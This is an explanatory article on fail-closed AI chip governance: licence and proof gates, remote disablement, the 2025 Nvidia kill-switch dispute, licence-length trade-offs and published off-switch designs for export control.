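# Fail-closed AI chips, remote disablement and the 2025 kill-switch controversy

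## What does it mean for an AI chip to fail closed?

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best-known examples are the graphics processors (GPUs) that the American company Nvidia sells for data centres, such as the H100. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most capable AI chips to China, and researchers have proposed chips that would enforce such rules themselves. Such a chip would contain a gate, which is a part of the chip or its firmware (the built-in software that runs the hardware) that permits or blocks computation depending on the result of a check. A gated chip fails closed if it blocks computation whenever the check fails or returns no result.

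### Why gate a chip at all

Chips are easier to regulate than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hard to track, because chips are physical objects and few companies can make the advanced ones. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, add that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, so a rule aimed at them need not affect much else.

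The most immediate reason to make chips fail closed is to deter smuggling. Export rules take effect at the point of sale, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that they provide no way to check afterwards where a chip went or who is using it. A chip that needs regular approval to run would lose most of its value to a smuggler. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposed a licence for this purpose, a signed approval that lets a chip run for a limited time or number of operations. Stolen chips would soon stop working, and anyone using smuggled ones would have to lie to a regulator to keep them running.

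The same machinery could serve much broader aims. If someone discovered a dangerous capability in a new AI system, a regulator could withhold licences generally, not only from smugglers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes such a scheme, in which a national regulator or treaty body issues time-limited licences that work as a pause button for AI development.

A more ambitious idea is to run only programs that come with a proof of safety. One origin of this idea is *Provably safe systems* (2023), by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which proposes that data-centre GPUs run only proof-carrying code. Proof-carrying code, a concept from George Necula's 1998 thesis, is software that comes with a formal, machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a stated specification. Proofs are hard to find but easy to check. One checker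 that Tegmark and Omohundro cite is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows only in proportion to the length of the proof. An untrusted AI system could therefore write both the program and the proof, as long as it did not write the checker.

A proof covers only what the specification states, and Tegmark and Omohundro would have humans write the specification with AI assistance. They also expect that most of the powerful programs that could pass such a gate will not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Read strictly, their rule would block the models people buy AI chips to run until someone converted them into code that is easier to verify. Requiring a licence instead is much less demanding, and Intel already does something similar by selling licences that unlock extra functions on some of its processors.

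### One gated job, step by step

Take an operator, meaning whoever runs the chips, who wants to train a model on a licensed chip. The certifier is whoever issues the approvals that the gate accepts, which might be a regulator, a manufacturer or a group of parties. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, sets out the exchange roughly like this:

1. The chip powers on with a usage allowance of zero, so the gate blocks the job. The chip generates a nonce, a number that it will use only once, and the operator passes it to the certifier.
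2. The certifier decides whether to approve. If it does, it signs a licence that is valid for that nonce alone and sends it back.
3. The gate checks the signature and the nonce. If both are right, it adds a set amount to the allowance.
4. The job runs, and every authorised operation takes one off the allowance.
5. If the allowance reaches zero, the gate halts the computation until another valid licence arrives.

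The signature in step 2 relies on a pair of linked keys. The certifier signs with a private key, which it keeps secret. The chip holds only the public key, which can confirm that a signature came from the private key but cannot produce one. If anyone alters the licence after signing, the check fails. Taking the chip apart would not help an attacker forge a licence, but stealing the certifier's private key would let them issue as many as they like.

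A valid signature shows who approved a licence but not when. Without the nonce, an operator could save an old licence and load it repeatedly. The nonce prevents this because the chip has picked a new number, and the old licence matches only the old one. Petrie's nonces are 128 bits long. Even after 36 trillion approved licences, the chance that a new random nonce matches an earlier one is about 1 in 10<sup>25</sup>.

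Petrie's 2024 design normally doesn't use nonces. The licence is a small file that names one chip and includes a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that time a processor's work. His example allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles a second would use up in just under eight days. The chip accepts the file only if it names the right device, has a higher serial number than any licence used before, grants a reasonable number of cycles and has a valid signature. If there is no such file in its memory, the chip reports an error and computes nothing.

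With a proof gate, the operator submits a program together with its proof. A checker tests the proof against the specification, and the gate then runs the program or blocks it. Nobody outside has to respond for each job, so a proof gate could in principle keep working without an outside connection indefinitely, whereas a licence gate can do so only until its approvals run out.

### Closed, open and degraded

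An electric door lock fails closed if it needs current to release the bolt, because the door stays locked when the power goes out. It fails open if it needs current to hold the bolt, because a power cut then unlocks the door. Similarly, a gate on an AI chip fails closed if it blocks computation when a check returns no result, and fails open if it allows it.

A system can also fail into a degraded mode, in which it runs at reduced speed or function instead of stopping completely. For example, when a traffic-light controller detects that it is about to show green in conflicting directions, it switches every light to flashing, and drivers cross slowly. O'Gara and colleagues allow for this in AI chips, which might shut down or only lose capacity when a licence expires. Ansari describes a scheme from the research institute RAND in which an expired licence would leave a GPU at 1% of its normal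 performance. That would be too slow for training a large model, but it might be enough to run a small service. The nearest official term is "fail soft", which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines in its *fail soft* entry as shutting down only the affected and non-essential functions.

The term "fail safe" needs care. In its *fail safe* entry, NIST defines it as ending a system's functions in a way that prevents damage to specified data, property or life, but acknowledges that security may still suffer. A fire exit that unlocks in a power cut is fail safe, and it also fails open. Security engineers tend to see failing open as a defect. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues weaknesses in computer systems, lists "failing open" as another name for a design that falls back to a less secure state than others available to it. By that standard, an AI chip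 should stop in cases of doubt. A hospital whose scanner depends on the chip might well disagree, and defining the terms doesn't settle which rule the chip should follow.

### A refusal is not a silence

The definition of failing closed covers two quite different events. The check may return a negative answer, for example because the signature is forged, the licence names another chip, or the proof contains an error. Or it may return no answer, perhaps because the certifier's servers are down or somebody has cut a cable. A negative answer is evidence about the job or the operator, but a missing one may be evidence only of an outage.

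Licence schemes blur this distinction. In both of Petrie's designs, a certifier refuses an operator by not sending a licence, so the chip cannot distinguish a refusal from an outage. The 2025 paper therefore treats network disruption as an attack. It proposes licences that last for days, to leave time for repairs, and backup routes such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site by hand.

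A regulator may deliberately treat an inconclusive check as a failed one. Suppose it estimates a chip's location from the delay of its replies, and the replies come back too slowly to show where the chip is. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the regulator could assume the chip is in a prohibited location. An honest operator with a congested connection would then fail the check. The paper lists false positives among the open problems.

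*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a version that allows more time before a chip is blocked. Each AI chip would be sealed in a tamper-proof case with a second processor, which monitors everything that goes in or out and can enforce rules set by anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states. That processor could block the AI chip if it missed a required firmware update, due every three months or so, whether the operator had refused the update or it had never arrived.

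The gate can also mistakenly block a job that the certifier approved. If a licence file gets corrupted on its way to the chip, its signature no longer matches and the gate rejects it.

### Five mechanisms under one name

The public dispute that began in 2025 over Nvidia's chips conflated five things that differ in who can act, what the operator knows and whether the chip can be stopped.

| Mechanism | Who can act | Does the operator know? | Can it stop the chip? |
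|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Whoever runs the servers that time the chip's replies | Normally yes | Not by itself; only if a gate depends on the result |
| Attestation | The chip signs a report, and an outside party checks it | Normally yes | Not by itself; only if a gate depends on the report |
| Dead man's switch | The certifier, by withholding approval, or anyone who can block delivery | Yes, if the operator handles the renewals | Yes, once the current approval runs out |
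| Kill switch | Someone other than the operator, from a distance | Perhaps | Yes |
| Backdoor | Whoever planted it or has found it | No | Only if the hidden access extends that far |

Location verification measures how far a chip could be from a known place. A server there sends the chip a challenge and times how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres away, and using several servers can narrow the area down. Ansari rates the software version as achievable in the near term and cites an estimate that setting it up and maintaining it for several years would cost less than $1 million. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the proposed US Chip Security Act would also accept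 less technical methods, including facility inspections, pings and company attestations, which are statements by firms rather than attestation by chips.

In attestation, in the technical sense, the chip gathers facts about itself, such as its firmware version, and signs them with its own private key. An outsider then checks the signature against the public key that the manufacturer has on record. This reverses the roles in a licence, which the certifier signs and the chip checks. The H100 already supports attestation, which has an ordinary commercial use in letting cloud customers confirm that a rented machine is in the state the provider promised.

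A dead man's switch is named after devices such as the pedal in a train cab that stops the train if the driver stops pressing it. Petrie chose this arrangement because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a shielded chip in an unknown place with no internet connection. A chip that stops by default needs no such signal. However, any interruption to the approvals, deliberate or accidental, also switches the chip off.

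Whether that makes it a kill switch depends on the definition. If a kill switch is any means by which someone other than the operator can disable a chip remotely, then a dead man's switch controlled by a certifier is one, and Ansari does call Petrie's design a hardware kill switch. Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* gives a narrower account, describing built-in controls that could disable GPUs remotely "without user knowledge and consent". A licensing scheme that the buyer knew about and agreed to would count under the broad definition but arguably not under Nvidia's. The post clearly distinguishes kill switches from optional software that the user controls, such as remote wipe on a phone, which lets the owner disable the device.

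A backdoor is an undisclosed way to bypass a device's normal protections and access or control it. It might allow someone to stop the chip, but it could also quietly copy out a customer's data without interrupting a computation. A published licensing scheme is not a backdoor, however much power it gives the certifier, because it is disclosed, though it could still have a backdoor hidden inside it. Petrie lists this among the threats to his own design, since someone in the supply chain might tamper with the circuits, either to run chips without a licence or to misuse the gate.

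## What should a chip do when a check fails or the certifier goes offline?

The right response depends on what has gone wrong. An error in a proof is a reason to refuse that job. A certifier outage doesn't cast doubt on the job, so ending a month-long training run because of one would be disproportionate. Published designs mostly cover licence expiry, with much less on faults in the gate itself or the keys it relies on.

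### The available responses

The simplest response is to stop immediately. This leaves an attacker the least to exploit but destroys unsaved work. Developers of large models guard against hardware faults by regularly saving a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume. If they save one every hour, an abrupt stop loses an average of half an hour of work on every chip in the run.

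The gate could instead let the operator save the work and then stop the chip. That requires a way for data to leave the chip after the arithmetic has stopped. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a throttle can limit one capability and leave others intact, so a gate might block arithmetic but allow memory transfers. Petrie's 2025 design could make this harder, because the circuits he suggests gating include the switches that route data around the chip. Expiry is foreseeable, so an operator who is warned while some of the allowance remains shouldn't lose any work.

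Degraded mode can be almost as severe as a stop. Ansari attributes to RAND a fallback to 1% of normal performance, which would leave a smuggler with 10,000 unlicensed chips the equivalent of 100 at best. An honest operator caught in an outage would also lose 99% of their capacity, though they could probably still run diagnostics and copy out data. Ansari adds that RAND likened the scheme to Intel On Demand, which sold licences for extra processor functions. That precedent has weakened because Intel, according to TechSpot, archived the project's code in November 2025 and no longer plans to support it. Intel's scheme was also less severe, since a processor without a licence lacked only the extra functions.

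Milder throttling looks feasible, at least in simulation. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, modelled an Nvidia A100 running language-model workloads and restricted parts of its memory system. Cutting a single resource to an eighth of its normal level reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed in well under a millisecond. The effect depended heavily on the type of work, so anyone who specifies a degraded mode has to decide which work to spare. Slowing the chip's shared cache cut performance by 80% when a model was generating text but barely mattered when it was reading a prompt. Shrinking that cache instead slowed prompt reading and had little effect on text generation.

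Ma and colleagues instead wanted to slow down an AI model that might be misbehaving on a chip its owner is entitled to use. An 80% cut would be a weak penalty for smuggling, because five throttled chips could replace one normal chip, but it might suit an outage better. Ma and colleagues also object that shutting down a whole chip stops harmless work and creates a single point of failure. Throttling addresses the first problem better than the second, because if it depends on the same licence server, an outage there would still slow every chip, though it would do less damage than a shutdown.

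A grace period keeps the chip at full speed for a while after a missed renewal. This helps an operator whom the certifier has refused just as much as it helps an honest operator during an outage.

The most permissive response is to keep running and log the failure. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, promotes a location check that works this way. A chip moved to another country would keep working, and any consequences would come from the people who read the report. Ansari describes a stricter "region locking" proposal that would disable a chip's functions if nobody could verify its location.

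### Matching the response to the failure

None of these responses suits every failure. The table pairs each failure with the one that seems to fit it best.

| Failure | Fitting response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid proof | Refuse the job immediately; leave other jobs alone | The checker found an error, and a job that has not started has no work to lose |
| Missing proof | Refuse the job immediately | Otherwise anyone could pass the gate by submitting no proof |
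| Fault in the checker | Start nothing new and try a second checker; let approved jobs continue, with a log entry | A crash is not evidence against any job |
| Unreachable certifier | Continue on the current licence, allow a limited grace period or degraded mode, then save and stop | The cause is probably an outage, but an operator can fake one |
| Signing key expired on schedule | Accept both the old and the new key for an overlapping period | The certifier can plan for the change |
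| Signing key revoked after a theft | Reject new licences under that key; allow a short grace period to obtain one under a backup key | The thief can sign licences, but honest operators also depend on the key |
| Lost clock or counter state | Treat the allowance as zero, save if possible and request a new licence | Otherwise an operator could extend a licence by resetting the chip |

A checker can also fail by accepting bad proofs. No failure rule helps then, because the gate receives an ordinary pass. Somebody has to find the bug and send out a corrected checker.

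Theft of a signing key is the hardest case in the table. How well the certifier can respond depends on where the chip keeps the matching public key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) puts it in the firmware, which the manufacturer can replace with a signed update, but an operator who profits from the stolen key has a strong incentive to block that update. Petrie's 2025 design wires the key permanently into the circuit, which protects it from tampering but also means it can't be replaced. A chip with only one such key would accept the thief's licences for the rest of its life. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to sign together, and using different keys for different batches of chips so that one theft exposes only one batch.

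In some designs, a chip loses its counter whenever the power goes off. The allowance in Petrie's 2025 design starts at zero each time the chip powers on. In his 2024 design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remained of a partly used licence, unless it has secure memory to store the balance. This is harsh on honest operators, but if a restart refilled the allowance, operators could keep restarting the chip instead of getting another licence.

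The 2024 design is equally strict about its usage meters. Petrie suggests that the chip compare several readings and discard the rest of the licence if they disagree, since a mismatch may indicate tampering. A faulty sensor would also trigger this, and an honest operator could lose nearly a full licence.

Clocks raise a similar problem, because an operator who can set a chip's clock back can keep using a licence past its expiry date. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists accurate timekeeping among its design requirements for time-based rules like this. Counting clock cycles, as Petrie's 2024 design does, removes the need to know the date. But the licence doesn't run down while the chip is idle, so a chip could sit in a warehouse for a year and still have a valid licence.

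### What still works without a connection

A chip can check a proof offline, since the program, the proof, the checker and the specification can all sit on the machine. Petrie and Aarne want automated checks on the device for two further reasons: they are fast, and they spare developers from showing an auditor the details of their models.

A disconnected chip can't receive updates or warnings. Suppose researchers discover that the specification doesn't cover a dangerous behaviour. Connected chips could get a corrected version within hours, but a disconnected one would go on approving programs under the old rules. It would also miss a fix for a bug in the checker or a warning about a stolen key. Petrie and Aarne would allow a change of rules only if enough of a pre-specified group of stakeholders authorised it, so those stakeholders must be reachable too.

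A regulator could give the rules an expiry date, so that a chip with expired rules would stop running jobs until it received the current version. The chip would then depend on the certifier again, though less often. A proof gate therefore can't be both fully independent of the certifier and open to correction. Independence may be worth having for a rule that is unlikely to change, but the rules for AI are likely to change a good deal.

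Licences depend much more directly on the certifier, but not necessarily on the internet. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* allows licences to be delivered on physical media and people to handle requests by hand. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests that the owner of offline chips could collect the chips' identity numbers and email them to the regulator.

If a cable is cut, a courier can still deliver the certifier's signed messages, but this doesn't help if the certifier can no longer sign. Petrie warns that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the signing keys, the chips that relied on them would be permanently disabled, and he recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places. Shared control adds another risk. If several governments must all approve a training run, one that doesn't reply can block it, and Ansari lists how to handle an unresponsive signatory among the unsolved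 problems.

### How long should a licence last?

A long licence lets honest operators keep running their chips during an outage, but it also lets a stolen chip run for longer. A simple model shows how these two effects are linked.

Say that a licence lasts L days, and that each chip renews when m days remain, which brings it back up to L. If the chips renew at different times, their remaining life at any moment is spread evenly between m and L. When the certifier is unreachable for D days, the chips with less than D days left will halt. For an outage longer than m and shorter than L, this gives:

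share of the fleet halted = (D − m) / (L − m)

No chip halts if the outage length D is at most m, the time left on a licence when it is renewed. All of them halt if D is at least L, the full licence length. With seven-day licences that chips renew when three days remain, a four-day outage halts (4 − 3)/(7 − 3), or a quarter of the fleet. These chips halt gradually over the fourth day, so a fleet of 10,000 would lose about 1,250 of its 40,000 chip-days, or around 3% of its output over the outage.

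A chip that someone diverts just after a renewal can run for the full L days, even if the certifier refuses every later request. The following table compares some possible settings.

| Licence length (L) | Days left at renewal (m) | Time between renewals | Halted by a 4-day outage | Halted by a 7-day outage | Longest run after diversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.5 | 12 hours | 100% | 100% | 1 day |
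| 7 days | 3 | 4 days | 25% | 100% | 7 days |
| 7 days | 6 | 1 day | 0% | 100% | 7 days |
| 30 days | 3 | 27 days | 4% | 15% | 30 days |
| 30 days | 10 | 20 days | 0% | 0% | 30 days |

Renewing licences early protects chips against certifier outages, and its drawbacks are small. If chips with seven-day licences renew every day, no outage of six days or less will halt them, and a diverted chip can still run for at most seven days. Compared with renewal every four days, the certifier has to handle four times as many requests, and a chip diverted at a random moment has 6.5 days left on average instead of five.

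Even with early renewal, guaranteeing that every chip survives an outage of D days requires a licence longer than D days, which means a diverted chip can also run for longer than D days. A grace period has the same drawback. Adding a day of grace has the same effect as adding a day to both L and m, so it prevents the shutdown of a quarter of the fleet in the first example but also lets a diverted chip run for eight days instead of seven.

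The formula applies to individual chips, but operators care about jobs, and a large training job usually stops if any of its chips does. In the four-day example, a job on eight chips with unrelated renewal dates would have only about a 10% chance of keeping all eight running, and a job on thousands would have almost none. The operator could reduce the damage by renewing all the chips in a job together, so that only about a quarter of the jobs would stop. Renewing the whole fleet on the same day would go too far, because it would create a one-in-four chance of everything stopping.

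An outage also stops chips that restart and lose their allowance. If 1% do so each day, a four-day outage will stop about 4% of the fleet even if no licence expires. Petrie's 2024 design addresses this by letting a chip store several unused licences and load the next one when it restarts. With three spares, each lasting just under eight days, a chip that starts with a full licence could run for about a month. A smuggler would get the same extra time, so Petrie suggests that regulators ask for attested evidence that a chip has used its old licences before they issue more. A chip using his 2025 design cannot use stored licences after a restart, because each new licence has to match a new nonce.

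### Would it be better to fail open?

If a chip kept running whenever the certifier failed to answer, anyone could escape the licence by unplugging a cable. This is the central security argument for failing closed, and it is decisive against smugglers. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) argues that governments can impose safety mechanisms effectively only if they can be sure that no credible effort would flout them. A chip that kept running without the certifier would not meet this condition, because unplugging a cable takes almost no effort.

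Failing closed achieves very little during a genuine outage, however, because most unlicensed chips will have stopped already and nearly all the chips the outage halts are licensed. The benefit is that nobody gains by faking an outage, and how much that matters depends on the operator. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who spend little and badly want to avoid discovery from those who will spend heavily and don't care who finds out. A log entry may well be enough to deter the first group. If a well-known cloud company's chips stopped reporting, a regulator could call the company or visit its data centre, but it could do neither with a smuggler it can't locate.

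The availability argument looks weaker if only average cost is considered. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would regard a 1–2% increase in costs as a significant burden in typical cases, or 5% if regulation required it. A fleet that stopped entirely for one day a year would lose less than 0.3% of its annual capacity. The more serious problem is that an outage affects everyone at once, including services that have nothing to switch to. A hospital may not be able to postpone a scan, for example, whereas a research lab can resume training the next day.

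Web browsers have faced the same choice for much longer. A website proves its identity with a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the site's public key. If someone steals the site's private key, the authority can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to check with the authority's server whether a certificate was still valid, but most loaded the site anyway if the server didn't respond. Engineers call this "soft fail", a form of failing open.

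Attackers could easily exploit this weakness. To impersonate a website, an attacker generally has to control part of the network between the user and the site, and can usually block the revocation check from there too. In 2009 the security researcher Moxie Marlinspike showed that an attacker could also answer the check with a forged "try later" message, because the protocol did not require such messages to be signed. In 2012 Adam Langley, an engineer on Google's Chrome browser, compared soft-fail checks to a seat belt that snaps when you crash. Chrome later dropped most of its online checks and instead sent users a list of selected revocations.

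Langley did not want browsers to fail closed either. The authorities' servers would have become single points of failure, and an attack on one could have made many websites unreachable. Hotel and airport networks also often block everything except their sign-in page until the user has signed in. If that page had a certificate, the browser could not have checked it and would have refused to load the page.

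A later compromise had each website fetch a recent signed statement that its certificate was still valid and pass it to the browser. A site could also mark its certificate so that browsers would reject it if the statement was missing. Firefox enforced this rule but Chrome never did, and few sites adopted it.

The industry has since turned to shorter-lived certificates. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on common rules, voted to cut the maximum lifetime in stages from 398 days to 47 by 2029. Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit authority, switched off its servers for online revocation checks that August and now offers certificates that last about six days. A browser can check an expiry date without contacting a server, and it rejects expired certificates by default. Petrie proposes a similar arrangement for chips, with the same trade-off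 between a short lifetime and the need to renew on time.

The comparison supports expiry over online checks that fail open, and the security case is stronger for chips than for browsers. A browser's user wants the check to work, so an attacker has to get between the browser and the server that answers it. The operator of a gated chip may be the attacker, and already controls its network connection. But failing closed is less disruptive on the web, where someone who meets an expired certificate can often click past the warning, and a website whose authority goes down can get a certificate from another. A chip that accepts licences from only one certifier has no alternative when that certifier goes offline.

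## How would the proposed off-switches for AI chips work?

Three published designs describe in some detail how an AI chip could be made to stop working. One puts a licence check in the chip's firmware, another spreads thousands of small locks through its circuits, and a third seals the chip in a case with a second processor that monitors it. In April 2026, Ansari graded licence-based disablement, hardware off-switches and monitoring processors as needing research and development, meaning that they look technically plausible but have no working prototype. The closest product to reach customers is Intel's Anti-Theft Technology, which locked laptops that failed to check in with a server.

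### A licence check in firmware

Petrie proposed the firmware design in 2024 as a quick way to add an off-switch, because manufacturers might be able to install it on chips they had already sold. The firmware stops a chip that has used up its licensed clock cycles and has no other valid licence in memory.

An operator who could replace the firmware could remove the licence check, so secure boot makes the chip verify the manufacturer's signature on the firmware before running it. Rollback protection stops the operator from going back to an older signed version that has no licence check. The chip stores the lowest version number it will accept, and that number can only go up. The chip also needs an identity number that is hard to change, and a small memory that the operator can't rewrite, where it records which licences it has used. Otherwise one licence could run a chip forever, or run thousands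 of chips at once.

Nvidia's product brief for the H100 mentions secure boot and rollback protection. Petrie infers that the chip must also have secure memory to store the minimum version number, but he doesn't know how much of that memory is free. He suggests recording licences in unused eFuses, tiny links that a chip can change only once, and guesses that tens or hundreds might be available. If each licence used one eFuse, 100 eFuses would last about 770 days with his example licences of just under eight days. Five years of continuous use would take nearly 240 eFuses, or 100 eFuses with licences of about 18 days. The amount of free memory could therefore limit how short a regulator can make the licences.

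Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version would take six, and that existing chips could support the scheme within a year. He thought it would probably be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, which had to distinguish mining from other work. But a chip already in use would get the licence check only if its owner installed the update, and an owner who planned to pass chips to a smuggler would have a strong reason not to install it. Petrie suggested that governments could require the update by law, or that installing it could become a condition for buying more chips or keeping the warranty.

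The design's main weakness is physical attack. Secure boot relies on a single signature check, and someone with the right equipment may be able to interfere with the hardware so that the check gives the wrong result. Petrie acknowledges this, but expects such attacks to be expensive and difficult to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A mistake by the manufacturer could be cheaper to exploit. If the manufacturer signed seriously flawed firmware, an operator could install that version on any chip that hadn't yet been updated past it, and keep using it indefinitely.

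Nobody had acted on Petrie's one-year estimate by the time of Ansari's survey two years later, so it may have been optimistic. By then Petrie had turned to hardware. In his 2025 paper, he still called firmware the fastest option but warned that a sophisticated attacker could target its single points of failure.

### Thousands of locks on one chip

Petrie's September 2025 design would replace the single check with thousands, each done by a small circuit on the chip called a security block. Each block would generate its own nonces, check its own licences and keep its own usage allowance. When that allowance ran out, the block would stop doing its share of the chip's work.

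That share would be small but essential. One block might add numbers, while another might route data, sending it left if the first digit of its address is 0 and right if it is 1. When the routing block stops, data no longer reaches the right place and the computation goes wrong, even if the rest of the chip works. An unlicensed chip is useless because thousands of its parts have stopped working, and the design has no master switch that an attacker could find and bypass.

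Petrie chose a dead man's switch because an "off" signal might not reach a hidden chip. Petrie and colleagues add that the owner controls what information reaches any chip and could block a message telling it to stop. A licence reverses the owner's incentive, since the chip runs only if the licence gets through.

The blocks would take up very little room. Most of each block is the circuit that checks signatures, which needs roughly 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, and Petrie rounds the total for a block up to 40,000. The random-number generator can be as small as 70 transistors. For a chip with 10,000 blocks, the sum is:

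40,000 × 10,000 = 400 million transistors

400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5%

An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so the blocks would occupy about 0.5% of the chip if their transistors were packed as densely as the rest. Petrie accepts that the blocks could still complicate the chip's physical layout.

Petrie gets 36 trillion licences by multiplying 1,000 blocks per chip by a million chips, two licences a day and five years of 365 days, but the product is 3.65 trillion. His figure would fit 10,000 blocks per chip. The error doesn't affect his conclusion that nonces would almost never repeat, because fewer licences make a repeat even less likely.

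The number of blocks matters more for communication. To renew its licences, a chip has to send out a nonce from every block, which Petrie estimates at about 10 kilobytes in total. At 16 bytes per nonce, that is closer to 1,000 blocks than 10,000. A chip with 10,000 blocks would have to send 160 kilobytes, and a site with 100,000 such chips would send 16 gigabytes at every renewal. Petrie expects this to worry the operators of air-gapped data centres, which have no connection to outside networks. The worry is probably justified, because encrypted data looks just like random numbers, so stolen files could be sent out disguised as nonces.

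Petrie's design reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to protect every way in and the attacker needs only one. An attacker who defeats one block gains the use of only one adder or switch, and still has thousands more blocks to defeat without damaging the working circuits beside them. Petrie says in one place that an attacker would have to defeat every block and in another that a majority would be enough. If each block controls something essential, the attacker would have to defeat every block on any part of the chip they wanted to use. The main opponent he has in mind is a secret, non-state project with about $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, which allows at most $100,000 per chip, including the cost of obtaining it. Withstanding a government that attacks the chips openly is a more ambitious goal.

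Having thousands of copies is no help if they all share the same flaw, so Petrie suggests mixing several types of block:

- Some blocks could do without random numbers and use a permanent counter made of antifuses, which are connections that the chip can make once and never undo. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 of them.
- Others could share a secret key with the certifier, in case quantum computers learn to forge the usual signatures.
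- The simplest would use no cryptography at all. The block and the certifier would both hold the same 10,000 secret bits, and each licence would have to contain the 50 that the block asked for.

With the last type, every licence reveals part of the secret, so after 100 monthly licences as much as half of it could be exposed. An attacker could also try to extract the secret from any block that holds one. The main design avoids this risk by storing only a public key.

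Redundancy also makes chips more likely to fail for honest operators, because a licensed chip needs all its blocks to work. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the chip's life, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail. Petrie acknowledges this risk but thinks chipmakers can control it as they do for the many other ready-made circuits in a chip.

Nobody can add these blocks to a finished chip. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that changing all the leading chip designs would take one to four years. They add 2.7 to 3.9 years, using figures from the research institute Epoch AI, for the older chips to stop being useful for the most advanced AI development. Even if manufacturers had started work as soon as Petrie's paper came out, unlocked chips would have stayed useful until sometime between 2029 and 2033.

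### A second processor in a sealed case

A licence can only switch a chip on or off, but the flexible hardware-enabled guarantees proposed in April 2025 could also control what the chip does while it is on. A guarantee processor, sealed in the same enclosure as the AI chip, checks the chip's work against a set of rules. In what Petrie and Aarne call the interlock version, all data and instructions must pass through the guarantee processor's part of the hardware to reach the AI chip. The guarantee processor can stop the chip by cutting off that flow, which requires no changes to the chip's own circuits.

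Suppose a rule limits each training run to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Each guarantee processor keeps a log of how many operations every contributing chip has performed, and attaches it to any data it sends. A processor that receives data adds any new chips to its own log and keeps the higher count for chips already listed. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs another 1,000 and sends it back, A's log will show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, for a total of 3,000. A single running total would count A's 2,000 operations twice and give 5,000. The guarantee processor blocks any operation that would exceed the limit. Petrie and Aarne calculate that a log covering a million sources would take up only about 30 megabytes.

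How much work a blocked operator loses depends on when the check happens. If the developer can describe the whole computation in advance, as with a fixed number of steps on a simple model, the guarantee processor can reject it before it starts. The computation of a "mixture of experts" model can't be fully described in advance, because each input determines which parts of the model process it. The guarantee processor would have to check the operations as they happened, and might detect a violation weeks into a training run.

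The response also depends on what has gone wrong:

| Event | Response | Can the chip recover? |
|---|---|---|
| An operation would break a rule | The guarantee processor blocks it | Yes, the chip can still do permitted work |
| The licence or the set of rules expires | The guarantee processor blocks the chip or switches to a basic set of rules | Yes, after a renewal |
| The firmware is older than the licence allows | The guarantee processor blocks the chip | Yes, after an update |
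| Sensors detect tampering | The enclosure wipes secret keys and may disable the chip | Not if it disables the chip |

The basic rules, which the reports call a baseline ruleset, are a form of degraded mode. They might let chips without a current licence run in small clusters, or run particular programs that the authorities had approved as safe. Petrie and colleagues compare the baseline to a bill of rights, because it would guarantee some uses that no certifier could take away. For the same reason, nobody could force owners to accept a correction if the baseline turned out to have a loophole. Petrie and Aarne also find it hard to say how much the baseline should allow. Allowing too much would make the other rules ineffective, while allowing too little would be hardly different from shutting the chip off.

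Tampering would trigger a harsher response, in which the system erases its secrets, including the private key that the chip uses to sign statements about its work. To detect a breach, the enclosure might have a fine conductive mesh in its walls, with sensors that register a change in electrical resistance if someone cuts it. A battery would keep the sensors running when the power was off. Erasing the key may be enough if the aim is only to verify what chips have done, because a chip without its key can no longer sign those statements.

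Erasing the key is not enough if the rules also have to control what the chip does in future, because an attacker could discard the guarantee processor and keep using the AI chip. The enclosure would then have to disable the chip permanently. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding capacitors that store enough charge to burn out critical components, which manufacturers could do with existing designs. Alternatively, designers could build antifuses into the chip itself and have the system set them all at once. A more experimental option is to ignite a reactive material on the chip's surface. A false alarm would destroy a working chip under any of these methods, so Petrie and Aarne's design requirements include keeping false alarms rare.

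Petrie and colleagues would keep the tamper sensors and the destructive mechanism completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them remotely. If the separation held, someone who took over the guarantee processor could block the chip but could not use this mechanism to destroy it. To guard against a faulty guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest installing three from different manufacturers and letting two outvote the third. But they warn that extra processors could make sabotage more likely, because an attacker might need to compromise only one.

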